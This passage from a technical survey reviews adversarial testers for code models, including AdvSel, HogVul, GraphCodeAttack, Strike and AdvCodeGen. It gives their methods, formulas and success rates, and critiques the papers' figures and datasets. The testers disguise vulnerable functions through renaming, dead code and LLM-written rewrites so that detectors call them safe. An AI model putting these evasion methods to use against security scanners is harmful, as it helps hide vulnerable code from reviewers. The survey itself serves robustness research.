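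### AdvSel: discarding weak variants halfway through the model

AdvSel is an add-on for other testers. The tester generates variants as usual, and AdvSel selects which ones get a full run of the target model. In *Cost-Effective Adversarial Attacks Against Code LLM With Model Attention*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) based it on a study of what happens inside a model when a variant succeeds.

The researchers use "attention" to mean the importance a model gives to each part of its input. They tested CodeBERT and CodeT5 with ALERT, RNNS and WIR-Random, a simpler tester that ranks variables by importance and then picks new names at random. They paired each successful variant with a failed one from the last round of the same search and listed the five words in each that were most important to the model. They then counted how many of these words were also in the top five for the original program.

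On CodeBERT, the average overlap was 19% to 32% for successful variants and 21% to 43% for failed ones, depending on the task and tester. Sun and colleagues call this shift from the original pattern "attention deviation". In 15 of 18 settings, the difference between successful and failed variants was already statistically significant in the model's first layer, so a tester may not need to run the whole model to detect it.

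Deviation in the model's attention is an imperfect guide on its own to which variant will succeed. In 6% to 16% of the pairs, the failed variant had deviated more than the successful one. Sun and colleagues examined 380 such failures. About 93% had lowered the model's confidence in the correct class, but not enough to change its prediction, and the rest had raised that confidence.

AdvSel therefore uses two proxy models, which estimate a variant's chances from the first half of the target's layers (six of CodeBERT's 12):

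- The attention proxy compares the attention scores of the variant with those of the original program by cosine similarity. It ranks the least similar variants first.
- The deviation direction proxy is a small classifier that predicts the correct label from the target's internal vectors at the halfway layer. Sun and colleagues trained it on training programs that the target classifies correctly. It ranks variants by how far they lower its own probability for the correct class.

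If a variant has rank r₁ in one list and r₂ in the other, its combined score is

1/(r₁ + p) + 1/(r₂ + p),

where p is a smoothing constant. AdvSel sends the top half of the variants through the remaining layers to get the target's actual prediction. A wrong estimate can make the tester miss a fault, but it cannot produce a false one.

Sun and colleagues tested AdvSel on five code models: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5, PLBART and UniXcoder. The four tasks were vulnerability detection, clone detection, defect prediction and detecting comments that do not match their code. The table gives the average effect of adding AdvSel to each tester.

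| Tester | Fewer queries | Less time | Loss in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 42.91% | 21.45% | 0.70 points |
| WIR-Random | 34.98% | 20.84% | 0.67 points |
| RNNS | 38.87% | 21.12% | 0.62 points |

RNNS benefits about as much as the others, so its choice of names by nearest neighbours still leaves many variants that AdvSel can discard.

Time falls by much less than queries because the query count ignores the partial runs. Every variant passes through half the layers, and half of the variants go on through the rest, so a round of the search takes

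½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

of the original computation. That is a saving of 25%, close to the 21% measured. In some settings the time fell much further, by 61% for RNNS on vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, which skipped layers alone cannot explain unless the search also took fewer rounds.

Some of the saved queries were unnecessary. In an ablation on CodeT5, Sun and colleagues replaced the two proxies with a random choice of half the variants. Averaged over the four tasks, this lowered ALERT's success rate by only 1.9 points, compared with 3.8 for RNNS and 6.7 for WIR-Random. On clone detection, WIR-Random's success rate fell from 24.79% to 14.63%.

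AdvSel is most useful when queries are scarce. With a limit of 300 queries per program, it raised average success rates by 4.71% to 55.09%. With a limit of 1,000, most of the testers on CodeT5 had plateaued with or without it, and AdvSel mainly made testing more efficient.

### AaceGen and the access that attention requires

AaceGen, the tester in *AACEGEN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses attention earlier in the search than AdvSel, which filters the results of another tester's edits. AaceGen uses the target model's attention to find the parts of a program that matter most to the prediction and edits those first. It also has a library of transformations for different kinds of code element, while Sun and colleagues tried AdvSel only with testers that rename variables. AaceGen limits the number of edits per program to keep the variants close to the original. It outperformed three other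 testers in experiments on nine combinations of task and model.

Both methods need more than a black-box interface provides. AaceGen needs the target's attention distributions. AdvSel needs class probabilities, the early layers' attention weights and internal vectors, and labelled programs to train its direction proxy. Sun and colleagues call this a grey-box setting and argue that it is realistic because interfaces and local installations often expose such signals for debugging.

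To save time, AdvSel needs more than access to the signals. It also has to stop the model halfway, store its state and resume later. On CodeBERT, AdvSel took 0.132 seconds per program with stored states, but 0.299 seconds when Sun and colleagues made the selected variants start again from the first layer. Testing without AdvSel took 0.263 seconds. A remote service that always runs the whole model would therefore offer no saving, even if it returned the attention weights. AdvSel best suits teams that test their own models, and these teams could also use gradients, either alone or with AdvSel. On defect prediction with GraphCodeBERT, adding AdvSel to the gradient-based CARROT cut its queries by 41% but also lowered its success rate by 0.8 points.

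## HogVul: searching names and structure together on vulnerability detectors

RNNS and ITGen only rename variables, so they miss any fault that requires a change to a loop or a branch. HogVul searches for new names and structural edits together. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) presented it in *HogVul*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI, as a robustness test for vulnerability detectors. (They are a different team from Yang, Shi and colleagues, who built ALERT.)

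Yang, He and colleagues illustrate the danger with a C function that adds up the numbers in an array. Its loop condition is `i <= length` instead of `i < length`, so the function reads one element past the end of the array. In the example, renaming the variable `sum` to `tmp_sum` changes the detector's answer from "vulnerable" to "safe", although the bug is still there.

### Testers that only add code

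DIP and GraphCodeAttack change a program's structure by inserting dead code and leave the names alone. Na, Choi and Lee published DIP in 2023. As Yang, He and colleagues describe it, DIP uses CodeBERT to choose where to insert code, then samples fragments at random and inserts them one after another. In one of their examples, DIP adds this line to a C function:

```c
string m_2 = "if (unlikely(err)) m->count = 0;";
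```

The line stores a statement as text in an unused variable. The statement never runs, but its words are still part of the model's input. C has no built-in `string` type, so the line as printed would not compile without an extra definition.

GraphCodeAttack chooses its dead code more carefully. Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, ran the target model on its training programs, ignoring the true labels, and turned each program into a syntax tree. A mining algorithm then looked for small patterns in the trees that separate the programs by predicted class. With two classes, a pattern's score is

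q = −(a₀a₁ + b₀b₁),

where a₀ and a₁ are the numbers of programs in each class that lack the pattern, and b₀ and b₁ are the numbers that contain it. The sum in brackets counts the pairs of programs, one from each class, that the pattern fails to tell apart. Suppose the model labels 100 programs vulnerable and 100 safe. A pattern that occurs in 80 of the vulnerable programs and 10 of the safe ones scores −(20 × 90 + 80 × 10) = −2,600. One that occurs in half of each class scores −5,000 and is less useful.

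GraphCodeAttack attacks a program by measuring how much the model's output changes when each statement is missing, then inserting a pattern next to the most important statement. A decision tree, trained to predict the model's output from the patterns in a program, picks the pattern most likely to change the answer. A separate version of CodeBERT fills in the pattern's missing names and values. GraphCodeAttack keeps the inserted code from running, for example by turning an inserted condition into `false && (...)`. Like CODA, it adds features of programs that the model puts in another class, but it mines them once per model instead of finding new references for every target input.

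Across three tasks and two models, GraphCodeAttack had an average success rate of 58%, compared with 44% for both ALERT and a version of CARROT that renames variables at random. On vulnerability prediction, it succeeded on 77% of programs against CodeBERT and 80% against GraphCodeBERT. But on clone detection against GraphCodeBERT it succeeded on only 5%, less than either of the other two attacks.

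Nguyen and colleagues also listed the three most frequent patterns in successful variants for each model. For vulnerability prediction, all six patterns involved control flow (branches or loops), compared with four of six for authorship attribution. Vulnerability detectors may therefore rely heavily on control flow, but a pattern can also be frequent because the decision tree selected it often.

### A swarm of renames

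HogVul chooses names by particle swarm optimisation, which improves a group of candidate solutions together. Each candidate, or particle, has a position in the search space and a velocity that determines how it moves. A position is a list of renames with one entry for each variable, much like a chromosome in ALERT. Some of the swarm's 20 particles start with the names most similar to the originals, as measured by FastText, and the rest start with random names from the candidate pool.

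Three influences determine a particle's velocity. Inertia keeps it moving as it did before. The personal best, P, pulls it towards the list of renames with which it has lowered the model's confidence most, and the global best, G, towards the best list that any particle has found. If X is the current position and V the old velocity, the new velocity is

V′ = ωV + c₁(P − X) + c₂(G − X).

Over 20 rounds, the inertia weight ω falls from 1.5 to 0.6, c₁ falls from 1.3 to 0.6 and c₂ rises from 0.6 to 1.3. The particles therefore explore on their own at first and later gather around the global best.

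Names are not numbers, so P − X needs a special meaning, which Yang, He and colleagues do not define. They adapted the search from a tester for English text. Its developers, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, score two words as 1 if they match and −1 if they differ. As printed, this rule makes a word less likely to change when it differs from the best one, so the signs are probably the wrong way round. Both testers then convert the velocity for each word or variable into a probability of changing it:

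σ(V′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V′)).

For example, count a mismatch as 1 and a match as 0. Halfway through the search, ω is 1.05 and c₁ and c₂ are both 0.95. A particle has renamed `copied` to `read_bytes`, which is also the name in its personal best, while the global best uses `total_read`. If the old velocity for this variable was 0.2, the new one is

1.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.16,

and the particle switches to `total_read` with a probability of about 0.76. It can change several names in the same round, and occasional random mutations bring in names that neither best list contains.

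The swarm alone is unlikely to make HogVul a strong tester, given how far a particle swarm fell behind RNNS in the earlier comparison.

### Changing structure when renaming stalls

HogVul has a second search channel for structural edits. It can swap `for` and `while` loops, convert `else if` branches to nested `if` statements and back, and replace `switch` statements and `do` loops. To decide what to edit, it counts how often each type of structure occurs in the program. If type i occurs sᵢ times, HogVul picks it with probability

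P(i) = φ(sᵢ) / Σⱼ φ(sⱼ),

where φ(s) is 1.8s for control flow and s for everything else. Take a function with two `for` loops, one `if`–`else` and four structures of a type that does not affect control flow. Their weights are 3.6, 1.8 and 4, so HogVul picks control flow with probability 5.4/9.4, or 57%. Without the extra weight, the figure would be 3/7, or 43%. Yang, He and colleagues tried seven weights from 1 to 3 and found the highest success rate at 1.8.

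CODA also chooses structural edits at random, but its probabilities come from programs of another class, which steers the target towards that class. HogVul's probabilities depend only on what the target input contains, so it has to use queries to determine whether an edit helps.

HogVul uses a stagnation counter to decide when to switch between its two channels. The counter goes up by one after each round that fails to lower the model's confidence further and resets to zero after an improvement. When it reaches two, the other channel takes over, starting from the best variant so far and keeping all of its edits.

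Suppose renaming `copied` to `total_read` lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.58, and two more rounds of renaming do not lower it further. HogVul then passes the variant to the structural channel, which changes `while (1)` to `for (;;)`. If the probability falls to 0.47, HogVul has found a fault. A tester limited to renaming could have stayed at 0.58.

### Does HogVul use gradients?

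HogVul chooses where to make a structural edit using what the paper calls "masking-based gradient analysis". An attack that used real gradients would not be black-box, but the paper's pseudocode has no gradient step. In the pseudocode, HogVul hides tokens, runs the model on the altered code and uses the results to score each position, much as ALERT does. If the software follows the pseudocode, this step is black-box, and "gradient" loosely refers to a change in the model's confidence.

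HogVul still needs class probabilities to identify a personal or global best. It may also need to know the target's base model. Yang, He and colleagues write that they take candidate names from a predefined vocabulary "following ALERT". If the target's base model generated that vocabulary, the grey-box objection to ALERT also applies to HogVul.

### Success rates

Yang, He and colleagues compared HogVul with ALERT and DIP on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, and averaged the results of ten runs. They used three datasets of C and C++ functions: Devign, a balanced sample of 20,000 functions from DiverseVul, and BigVul, which covers publicly reported vulnerabilities in 348 open-source projects.

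| Dataset | Model | ALERT | DIP | HogVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | CodeBERT | 78.35% | 59.75% | 89.71% |
| Devign | GraphCodeBERT | 79.02% | 49.45% | 91.60% |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 81.51% | 53.05% | 97.28% |
| DiverseVul | CodeBERT | 44.89% | 67.68% | 80.61% |
| DiverseVul | GraphCodeBERT | 46.15% | 59.59% | 81.73% |
| DiverseVul | CodeT5 | 59.98% | 74.53% | 96.50% |
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 56.02% | 67.65% | 75.29% |
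| BigVul | GraphCodeBERT | 56.06% | 56.00% | 90.00% |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 48.14% | 72.32% | 84.76% |
| Average | | 61.12% | 62.22% | 87.50% |

The paper's headline gain of 26.05 percentage points is the average of HogVul's leads over the two baselines. It is slightly too high because the paper gives the lead over DIP as 25.72 points, but the figure calculated from the table is 25.27. HogVul's average lead over the better baseline in each row, usually ALERT on Devign and DIP elsewhere, is about 17 points.

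Yang, He and colleagues also ran the testers on OpenSSL and NGINX, two projects absent from the other datasets. With the same settings, HogVul succeeded on 90% to 96% of programs, depending on the model, and again beat both baselines.

The main comparison omits CODA, which had combined renaming with structural edits three years earlier. HogVul's 26-point lead is therefore only over testers that make one kind of edit. An appendix compares it with stronger testers, but only on Devign. There, HogVul leads CODA by 2 to 5 points but trails SLODA on CodeBERT, 87.79% to 91.52%, contrary to the paper's claim that HogVul beats every baseline. SLODA, from *Statement level Adversarial Attack on Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025), inserts statements with features drawn from programs that the model gets wrong.

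Some of the high success rates probably reflect low confidence in the models' original predictions. On BigVul with GraphCodeBERT, HogVul changed 90% of the predictions but lowered the model's confidence by an average of only 0.18. A two-class prediction changes when the model's confidence in it falls below 0.5, so unless failed searches raised the model's confidence, its original confidence in the predictions that changed averaged at most about 0.5 + 0.18/0.9 = 0.70.

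The rates also depend heavily on the experimental setup. Jung, Li and colleagues (2026) also ran ALERT against CodeBERT on BigVul in *AdvCodeGen*, but it succeeded on 2.54% of functions instead of 56.02%. They attacked only vulnerable functions, filtered out near-duplicates and limited ALERT to 40 steps with five candidate names per token.

Jung and colleagues' other results support HogVul's emphasis on control flow, at least on BigVul. On average, a single control-flow rewrite changed CodeBERT's prediction on 70% of the BigVul functions it applied to, but on only 15% of those in Devign. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote these variants and may have changed more than instructed.

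### What each part contributes

Yang, He and colleagues tested HogVul's three parts (the choice of starting names, the swarm and the structural edits) alone, in pairs and all together. Pairs did better than single parts, and all three together did best. This supports combining names and structure, but it does not show which matters more, partly because the paper discusses the swarm-only version as if it were the version without the swarm.

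The evidence for the swarm itself is weaker. Yang, He and colleagues plotted the paths of four search methods and found that the swarm's candidates ended up closest together. They take this as a sign of good convergence, but a swarm stuck in a local optimum would also bunch together. A better test would give each method the same edits and compare how many faults they find.

### Queries per success

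Yang, He and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the success rate by the average number of queries per successful attack. A tester that succeeds on 80% of programs and averages 200 queries per success scores 0.4. HogVul had the highest score on six of the nine combinations of dataset and model. However, the measure excludes queries made on programs where the search fails, which can be most of the total.

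An experiment with a fixed budget includes those queries. The table shows each tester's results on Devign with 30,000 queries. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Tester | Programs tested | Success rate | Faults found | Queries per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 76 | 66.05% | about 50 | about 600 |
| DIP | 135 | 70.74% | about 95 | about 310 |
| HogVul | 436 | 88.18% | about 384 | about 80 |

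HogVul found four times as many faults as DIP and nearly eight times as many as ALERT. Its limit of 20 rounds with 20 particles probably helps, because it stops a failed search much sooner than ALERT's genetic algorithm would on a function with many variables.

The paper also reports an average of 124 queries per successful attack for HogVul. This does not fit the table, because 384 successes at that rate would take nearly 48,000 queries. Even at 124, HogVul would use far fewer queries per success than DIP and ALERT, for which the paper reports 463 and 600.

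## Strike: variants written by a language model

Strike, which Duan and colleagues presented in September 2026, uses a large language model to write new versions of each part of the program, whereas HogVul and CODA take their structural edits from a fixed list of rules.

Duan and colleagues argue that earlier testers fix the set of possible edits with little regard for the program under test. In their view, tools that only rename have too few edits to choose from, and CODA is limited by its reference programs, which it needs class labels to find. They expect edits written for the surrounding lines to fit better and vary more. A language model also needs no programs from another class, so Strike can test code summarisation, which CODA can't.

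The criticism applies more to CODA's renaming than to its structural edits. Duan and colleagues describe CODA as transferring blocks of code from its references, but for structural edits the references only determine how often CODA applies each rule. Strike also depends partly on other programs, because it takes its new names from them.

### Rewriting one block at a time

Strike parses the program and divides it into blocks. A statement block contains declarations, assignments or function calls, and a control block is a loop or a conditional. Where blocks are nested, Strike keeps only the innermost ones so that two rewrites never overlap. It then makes three passes over the program, each with its own prompt:

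1. **Dead code insertion.** The language model adds one to four lines that look like a developer's temporary checks. They must not change existing variables, call other functions or affect the control flow.
2. **Control structure replacement.** It rewrites a loop or conditional in an equivalent form and leaves the body alone.
3. **Statement reordering.** It changes the order of statements that do not depend on each other. Strike splits sequences of more than ten lines into smaller blocks first.

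Take the loop from the array-summing function shown earlier:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    s += a[i];
}
```

In the first pass, the language model might return this:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    int current = a[i];
    int is_last = (i == n - 1);
    s += a[i];
}
```

Nothing uses the two new variables, but they look more like leftovers from debugging than `if (0) { s = -1; }` does.

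Each request to the language model produces ten versions of one block. Strike removes duplicates and versions that do not parse. It then converts the rest into vectors with CodeBERT and keeps the five most similar to the original block. In the reordering pass, it also checks that every original statement is still there and that no statement has moved ahead of one whose result it appears to use.

A program with four blocks then has up to five rewrites of each block. Each block can also stay unchanged, so a single pass has up to 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, too many to test for every program.

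### A search that narrows when it stalls

Strike begins each pass by querying the target model on three variants. It keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct class and builds three new variants from it, each with one more rewrite. If none of them improves on the best variant so far, Strike tries three other rewrites.

After two failed batches in a row, the batch size drops from three to two. Two more failed batches reduce it to one, and another two end the pass. Any improvement brings the batch size back to three. A pass therefore stops after at most 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 unsuccessful variants in a row, and the next pass starts from the best variant found.

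This limits the computation spent on programs that resist structural edits. But the search builds on only one variant at a time, so it can miss two rewrites that help only in combination.

### Names from dissimilar programs

If the structural edits do not expose a fault, Strike starts renaming. It samples 256 programs from the public benchmark data, excluding the test set, keeps the 32 least similar to the target input, and collects all the names in them. For each name in the target input, it selects the 30 candidates most similar according to FastText.

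Strike looks for dissimilar programs and ignores their class, whereas CODA keeps the most similar programs of the second-ranked class. CODA's success rate fell by more than half when Tian and colleagues gave it random programs instead. If Strike also depended on similar programs from that class, its method of selection should have made it weak.

The difference probably comes from how the two testers use the names. CODA renames identifiers in a fixed order without measuring the effects, so it depends on a pool of names that already point towards the wrong class. Strike measures the effect of every candidate and picks the best, so it can benefit from a more varied pool even if most of the names are useless.

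Duan and colleagues varied the number of programs they kept, from 8 out of 64 to 128 out of 1,024, but always kept the least similar eighth. They did not compare this choice with keeping similar programs or a random selection.

Strike chooses renames by greedy search. In each round, it tries every candidate for every name it has not yet changed and makes the rename that gives the correct class the lowest probability. It makes this rename even if the probability goes up, and gives up only after two such rounds in a row.

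That is enough to solve the earlier example, in which renaming `a` raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.92, renaming `n` raises it to 0.91, and renaming both lowers it to 0.40. Strike would rename `n` first, because that raises the probability less, and find the fault in the next round by renaming `a` as well.

Strike can require many queries. With five names and 30 candidates for each, the first round takes 150 queries, the second 120, and so on, up to 450 in total. With 20 names, the maximum is 6,300. Strike also needs class probabilities throughout, so, unlike CODA, it could not test a vulnerability detector that returns only a label.

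### Success rates

Duan and colleagues tested Strike on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeGPT, which processes code from left to right and was built to generate text. They ran every experiment three times. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models, and a dash marks where a tester could not run on the task.

| Task | Strike | CODA | ITGen | BeamAttack | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 35.50% | 24.55% | 20.65% | 14.16% | 17.85% |
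| Vulnerability detection | 98.54% | 93.32% | – | – | 63.10% |
| Code summarisation | 73.51% | – | – | 37.26% | 48.45% |

Strike had the highest success rate in all nine combinations of task and model, and its lead over the best competitor was statistically significant in each. The paper gives ALERT's average on vulnerability detection as 61.10%, but ALERT's three results (50.49%, 62.46% and 76.36%) average 63.10%, which does not change the ranking.

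Strike's lead over CODA is 11 percentage points on clone detection and 5 on vulnerability detection, where CODA had little room for improvement. CODA also made more queries on vulnerability detection. Strike's results also vary by model. On summarisation, it succeeded on 90% of programs with CodeBERT, but only 66% with CodeGPT and 64% with CodeT5.

In one clone detection example, Strike found a fault after 152 queries, while it was still inserting dead code. The other four testers each made between 674 and 2,783 queries on the same program without finding one.

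Summarisation needs a different definition of success because the model doesn't predict a class. Duan and colleagues use the same criterion as Du and colleagues did for BeamAttack. They compare the model's summary with a human-written one using BLEU-4, a score based on shared sequences of up to four words. The attack succeeds if the score falls from above zero to zero.

This measure can count a good summary as a failure. Suppose the reference is "returns the sum of an array" and the model's new summary is "returns the total of an array". The two mean the same, but the score is zero because they share no sequence of four words. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not capture changes in meaning. Strike's 73.51% is therefore a rate of large changes in wording, and the rate of wrong summaries could be much lower.

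### Juliet or Devign?

A more basic problem with the vulnerability results is that the paper may name the wrong dataset. Duan and colleagues write that the functions come from Juliet, a collection of synthetic programs for testing tools that find security flaws. But they report 21,854 training, 2,732 validation and 2,732 test functions, and an accuracy of 63.76% for CodeBERT. Tian and colleagues give the same four numbers for another dataset, Devign.

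The three parts add up to 27,318, the size of Devign according to *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025). Juliet is much larger. *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that version 1.3 has 64,295 C and C++ test cases, each with a vulnerable function and a corrected one. For *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), researchers extracted about 118,000 functions from it.

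Someone could have drawn a sample of the same size from Juliet, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the accuracy matched too. Fine-tuning CodeBERT again might not give 63.76% even on Devign. The benchmark paper *CodeXGLUE* (2021) reports 62.1%.

ALERT's results also suggest that the Strike experiments used Devign. In those experiments, ALERT succeeded on 50.49% of programs with CodeBERT, close to the 53.62% that Tian and colleagues report for Devign. When Du and colleagues ran ALERT on CodeBERT with the Java part of Juliet, it succeeded on only 0.14%.

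The one piece of evidence for Juliet is that Duan and colleagues report running most of the altered functions inside Juliet's own test programs, which would not be possible with functions from Devign. This check is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its data.

Strike changed nearly all of the models' correct predictions (98.54%). That result is less impressive if these are the Devign functions, because the models were then only about ten points more accurate than one that always answers "non-vulnerable".

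The results for each class suggest that these predictions were fragile in both directions. Among the functions that CodeBERT had classified correctly, Strike produced a rewritten version that reversed the model's answer for 99.23% of the vulnerable ones and 98.50% of the safe ones.

### What the language model contributes

Strike's language model is OpenChat-3.5, an open model that Duan and colleagues ran on their own graphics card. It received an average of 5.4 requests per program on clone detection, 3.7 on vulnerability detection and 4.2 on summarisation. The query count excludes these requests, but the running time includes them.

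Strike made five or six requests to the language model per program, far fewer than its 906 queries per program on clone detection with CodeBERT. Each request takes much more computation than a query, however, because the language model writes ten versions of a block. At five usable rewrites per request, a typical program in this task gets at most about 27 rewrites, so most of the queries are probably used to test names.

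The ablation study also shows how much Strike depends on names. The table gives success rates averaged over the three tasks.

| Version of Strike | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.95% | 65.86% | 64.74% | 69.18% |
| No dead code | 67.04% | 61.38% | 58.15% | 62.19% |
| No control structure replacement | 69.76% | 58.63% | 55.76% | 61.38% |
| No statement reordering | 71.36% | 60.55% | 57.31% | 63.07% |
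| No structural edits at all | 63.04% | 53.23% | 48.38% | 54.88% |
| No renaming | 28.89% | 29.31% | 37.52% | 31.91% |

Removing all three kinds of structural edit lowers the average by 14 points, while removing the renaming lowers it by 37. The three kinds contribute about equally, and removing any one of them lowers the average by 6 to 8 points. Any one can partly make up for another, since the 14-point drop is smaller than the sum of the three separate drops.

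Without structural edits, Strike only does renaming and does not use the language model. It still succeeds on 54.88% of programs, compared with an average of 43.13% for ALERT on the same tasks and models. Renaming therefore accounts for about 12 points of Strike's 26-point lead over ALERT, and the language model's edits account for the other 14.

A stronger language model made little difference to Strike's average success rate. Duan and colleagues replaced OpenChat-3.5 with GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and the average over the three tasks on CodeBERT and CodeGPT went from 71.4% to 71.0%. The largest drop was on vulnerability detection with CodeGPT, from 98.82% to 91.54%, though Strike also made fewer queries per program there, 332 instead of 1,409.

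The study shows that structural edits help. It does not include a version of Strike that makes these edits with fixed rules, as CODA and HogVul do, so it does not show that a language model has to write them.

### Two newer detectors

Duan and colleagues also ran Strike and CODA on vulnerability detectors built from StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which have roughly ten times as many parameters as CodeBERT. Strike had the higher success rate on both. On the Qwen model, it succeeded on 99.96% of programs, compared with 96.18% for CODA.

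Before the attack, the larger models had an accuracy of 61% to 62%, slightly below CodeBERT's. The experiment shows that Strike works on more recent architectures, but it can't show whether a larger model that has learned the task well would be harder to fool.

### AdvCodeGen: a language model that follows rules

AdvCodeGen also uses a language model to write its variants, but specifies which change to make. Jung and colleagues gave it 19 rules in four groups: control statements, nesting depth, names and types, and operators. For example, one rule puts the body of an `if` statement inside a second `if (1)`, and another splits a long condition into several steps with temporary variables.

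For each block, AdvCodeGen picks one of the applicable rules at random and sends GPT-4o-mini the code with an instruction and an example. It discards results that do not parse and runs the detector on the rest. If the detector still finds the vulnerability, AdvCodeGen tries other rules, up to a limit. It needs only the detector's label because, unlike Strike, it does not rank variants by probability.

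Some of the rules can change a program's behavior if applied as written. One turns `if (C) A; else B;` into a `switch` that runs A when C equals 1 and B otherwise. In the C language, any nonzero value counts as true, so when the condition C is 2, the original runs A and the `switch` runs B. The language model may correct for this in a particular program, but the rule does not require it to.

Jung and colleagues tested AdvCodeGen on six detectors and two datasets, BigVul and Devign. An attack succeeded if the detector classified a vulnerable function as safe. AdvCodeGen's average success rate was 51.18%, compared with 16.64% for CODA, 16.09% for ALERT, 15.09% for AaceGen and 11.44% for CARROT. (The paper gives two success rates for AdvCodeGen against CodeBERT on Devign, 29.15% and 18.88%. The 51.18% average is consistent with the lower one.)

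The largest detectors were StarCoder2, with 3 billion parameters, and CodeGen2.5, with 2 billion. The table also includes a baseline in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote the code with no rules and no instruction to fool a detector.

| Detector | Dataset | ALERT | CODA | Simple rewriting | AdvCodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | BigVul | 0.66% | 2.01% | 55.56% | 81.51% |
| StarCoder2 | Devign | 1.87% | 13.04% | 40.35% | 52.91% |
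| CodeGen2.5 | BigVul | 1.25% | 6.21% | 49.69% | 65.92% |
| CodeGen2.5 | Devign | 15.29% | 10.21% | 28.45% | 60.25% |

Renaming tools hardly affected these detectors on BigVul, but rewriting by a language model fooled them on at least half of the functions. Simple rewriting succeeded 33.94% of the time on average across all six detectors, about twice CODA's rate. When Jung and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to evade the detector, the rate fell slightly, to 30.21%, whereas the rules raised it to 51.18%.

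GraphCodeBERT was an exception. On BigVul, AdvCodeGen succeeded on only 14.37% of its target inputs, compared with 52.07% for ALERT. Jung and colleagues suggest that the data-flow graph makes GraphCodeBERT more robust to changes in structure and more sensitive to names.

The experiment may make GPT-4o-mini look like a stronger attacker than it is. The model could repair a vulnerability while rewriting the function, for instance by adding a missing check, and the detector would then be right to call the result safe. Checking that the code parses would not catch such a repair.

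The detectors may also tend to call unfamiliar code safe. Their reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that only 5% or 6% of the functions in the BigVul test data are vulnerable, so "safe" is usually the right answer. Such a tendency would help explain why simple rewriting worked on 44% of functions on average in BigVul but on 22% in Devign, where the classes are nearly balanced. One weakness of the Devign results is that CodeGen2.5 was only 52.60% accurate on that dataset before any attack.

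Jung and colleagues came close to making the comparison missing from the Strike study. They wrote a second version of AdvCodeGen that applies the same 19 rules with a program instead of a language model, and ran both versions on BigVul. The language model's variants differed more in length and number of tokens, but not in the complexity of their control flow. However, they compared only the diversity of the code and did not report how often the rule-based variants fooled a detector.

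## The Luxembourg benchmark: separating the search from the supply of names

Strike finds more faults than ALERT even when it only renames variables. Its names, its search, or both may be better, but the comparison does not show which because Duan and colleagues gave Strike its own names as well as its own search. The same problem arises with RNNS, which, according to *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, differs from ALERT and MHM in the size and source of its name pool, the order in which it renames variables, and how it picks each name. Yang and colleagues controlled for names by giving MHM the same candidates as ALERT, but they tried only one source of names.

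Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, had made this criticism of attacks on models that read English text. They compared search algorithms on three fixed sets of permitted word swaps. Against a BERT model fine-tuned to classify Yelp reviews, greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of reviews with one set and 93.2% with another. Changing the search algorithm shifted the success rate by at most 17 percentage points with the first set and 24 with the second.

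In March 2025, Wen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Luxembourg, released a similar benchmark for testers that rename variables in code.

### Three sources of names, seven searches

The benchmark treats the names and the search as separate parts that can be combined freely. The names come from three sources:

- **Token-based names** are ALERT's kind, up to 30 for each variable, and come from CodeBERT.
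- **Code-based names** also come from CodeBERT, which proposes up to 500. The tester puts each one into the program, computes a vector for the whole program and keeps the 90 names that change this vector least.
- **Random names** are strings of random characters.

In one C function with a parameter called `pic`, the token-based replacement was `pc`, the code-based one `pics` and the random one `IXSfZ`.

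Greedy search, the genetic algorithm and MHM work much as they do in the original testers. Beam search keeps the two best variants at each step. PWVS is a greedy search that remeasures each variable's effect after every rename. CodeAttack is a greedy search that rejects names that change the program too much.

The seventh search, RNNS, is only part of the original tester. According to Wen and colleagues, it ranks the variables as the original does and then searches greedily. The original's search vector would have little effect here anyway, because it selects 60 names at a time from a large pool and a token-based list has only 30.

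Wen and colleagues ran these combinations on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. The tasks were authorship attribution, clone detection, vulnerability prediction on Devign, and classifying Java programs by which of 250 contest problems they solve.

### Most searches do about equally well

The table gives success rates averaged over the 12 combinations of task and model. The last column compares the number of queries with that of greedy search, using token-based names.

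| Search | Random names | Token-based names | Code-based names | Relative queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.68% | 45.14% | 50.98% | 1.0 |
| RNNS | 45.62% | 45.76% | 51.70% | 1.1 |
| PWVS | 46.17% | 46.13% | 51.81% | 1.3 |
| Beam | 47.09% | 46.10% | 52.32% | 1.8 |
| CodeAttack | 23.56% | 46.03% | 50.37% | 5.4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 53.22% | 49.28% | 53.52% | 6.2 |
| MHM | 45.60% | 38.00% | 37.16% | 7.1 |

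With token-based names, five of the seven searches, including RNNS, are within one point of each other. RNNS led ALERT by an average of 18 points in its own paper, but here it beats plain greedy search by 0.6. Its original lead must therefore have come mostly from its large pool of real names, or from the search vector that makes such a pool usable, and hardly at all from how it ranks variables.

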